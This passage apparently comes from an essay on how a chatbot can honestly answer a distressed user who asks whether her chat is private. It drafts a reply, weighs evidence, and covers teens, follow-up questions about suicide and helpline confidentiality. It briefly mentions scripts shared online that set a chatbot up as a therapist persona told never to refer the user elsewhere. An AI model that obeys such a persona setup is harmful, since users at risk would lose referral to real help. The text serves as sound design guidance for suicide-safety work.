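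A better answer would be: "I can't call or message anyone from this chat, but I can't promise it will stay private. Software checks for signs of serious danger, and trained staff may read what it flags. If you've chosen a trusted contact and the staff are seriously worried that you might hurt yourself, they may send that person a short message. OpenAI says it may tell the police about threats to other people, but not about suicidal thoughts. What worries you most about someone finding out? And are you having thoughts of killing yourself?"

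| What the better answer does | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to promise privacy | The promise would be false, and she might discover this during a crisis | OpenAI's published rules; some hotline users became more guarded after a rescue they had not agreed to |
| Names who might read the chat and who might hear about it | She may be imagining something worse | Blanchard's clients asked for such explanations, but no trial has tested one in a chatbot |
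| Separates suicidal thoughts from threats to others | "Report" often suggests the police, and the rules differ | OpenAI's published rules |
| Writes "OpenAI says" | The model can't guarantee what the company will do, and the law allows disclosure in an emergency | Judgment |
| Asks what worries her | The next reply can then address that fear | Clinical judgment |
| Asks directly about suicide | Some people disclose only if someone asks | Good evidence that asking is safe when a researcher does it |
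| Leaves the helpline for the next reply | She asked a question and should get an answer first | Survey respondents preferred acknowledgment before crisis resources, but they were ranking imagined replies |

The better answer is still long for someone in distress, and asking two questions at once may be too much. A designer could reasonably leave the question about her worries for later. Cutting the sentence about staff would be harder to justify, because it is the most likely to change what she says next.

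Whiteside advises judging urgency first. If a user writes that she is about to act, or already has, the chatbot should direct her to emergency help before explaining who reads chats. If she asks again, it can answer in one sentence and return to keeping her safe.

The answer would also be wrong for a 15-year-old with a linked account, because a parent might receive an alert. When the user is a teenager, the chatbot needs access to whether the account is linked. If it doesn't have that information, it should tell the user.

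Roleplay raises another difficulty. Sophie Rottenberg had set up ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry, and Whiteside says that suicidal people share scripts online for building such characters, including instructions not to refer the user to anyone. A user who asks "Harry" whether their sessions are confidential may want to know whether the actual chat is private. A reply in character could wrongly imply that the chat has the confidentiality of real therapy. It is safer for the chatbot to step out of the role to answer, even if that spoils the illusion the user wanted.

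Whiteside also wants chatbots to remind suicidal users that they are talking to a machine. The reminder is true, but it is a misleading answer to a question about privacy unless the chatbot adds that people may read the conversation.

### If she takes it back

She might reply, "Never mind, I'm just tired." She may be tired, or the answer may have persuaded her to keep quiet.

One more gentle question might help, because many of the young Australians who had not told their professional about suicidal thoughts said one reason was that the professional had never raised the subject. The chatbot might write, "That sounds exhausting. Sometimes people say that when they're also thinking about suicide. Is that true for you?" The second sentence makes "yes" seem less unusual, and the user can still say no. Clinicians often phrase difficult questions this way, but it's a guess whether this works as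 well in a chatbot.

Most people who say they are tired are only tired, which is a reason not to ask them all about suicide. Suppose 10,000 users write something similar and 2% of them are suicidal. A chatbot that asks them all will question 9,800 people who are not suicidal, or 49 for every one who is. If half of the 200 suicidal users answer honestly, the chatbot will identify 100 people it would otherwise have missed. That may justify 9,800 slightly awkward questions, but not 9,800 messages to relatives. So a company can reasonably set a lower threshold for asking a question than for alerting anyone.

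Someone who writes dark poetry or complains about work every evening could face the question dozens of times and might start to feel like a suspect. A chatbot could limit this by asking only when several signs appear together, then accepting the answer unless something new happens. The number of signs to require is a matter of judgment, and a chatbot that requires more will miss more people.

If answering "yes" to a chatbot's question about risk can send the chat to a reviewer, a user who hasn't asked about privacy may not realize it. Warning everyone first would be more honest, but might lead some people to answer "no". Therapists largely avoid this conflict by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, and a chatbot could do the same with a clear page at sign-up. Without such an explanation, it seems fairer to mention the possible consequence along with the question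 than to wait for the answer.

Under a passage of the October Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may raise things a user has overlooked and help them reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as their actual decision. The passage's example is an angry email, not suicide, but it suggests that the chatbot here may tell her that it is still concerned and why, but should not insist that she is hiding something. The chatbot can't know that, and an accusation could end the conversation whether or not it was correct.

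### What a stock reply teaches

Chatbots often respond to any mention of suicide with a standard paragraph and a helpline number. A user who sees the same paragraph three times can work out what prompts it. If they found it unhelpful, they may not mention suicide next time, so the company will miss a sign of risk and the chatbot won't be able to discuss it with them.

This is only an inference from two studies. Respondents disliked generic replies in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, and participants lowered their ratings after a pop-up in the phone study by Bentley and colleagues. A hotline paragraph is much milder than a phone call, so its effect may be smaller, but users see it far more often.

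The chatbot should still give the crisis line number, since some people will call it, and Anthropic's constitution requires a referral or basic safety information when a life is at risk. But it can first respond to what the person wrote, and explain why it is suggesting a call.

The chatbot also needs to be accurate about the 988 crisis line, because someone who asks whether a chatbot will report them will probably want to know whether 988 will. It would be false to say that calls are completely confidential. The chatbot could explain that counselors usually try to agree on a plan with the caller, but may send help without permission if they believe the caller's life is in immediate danger.
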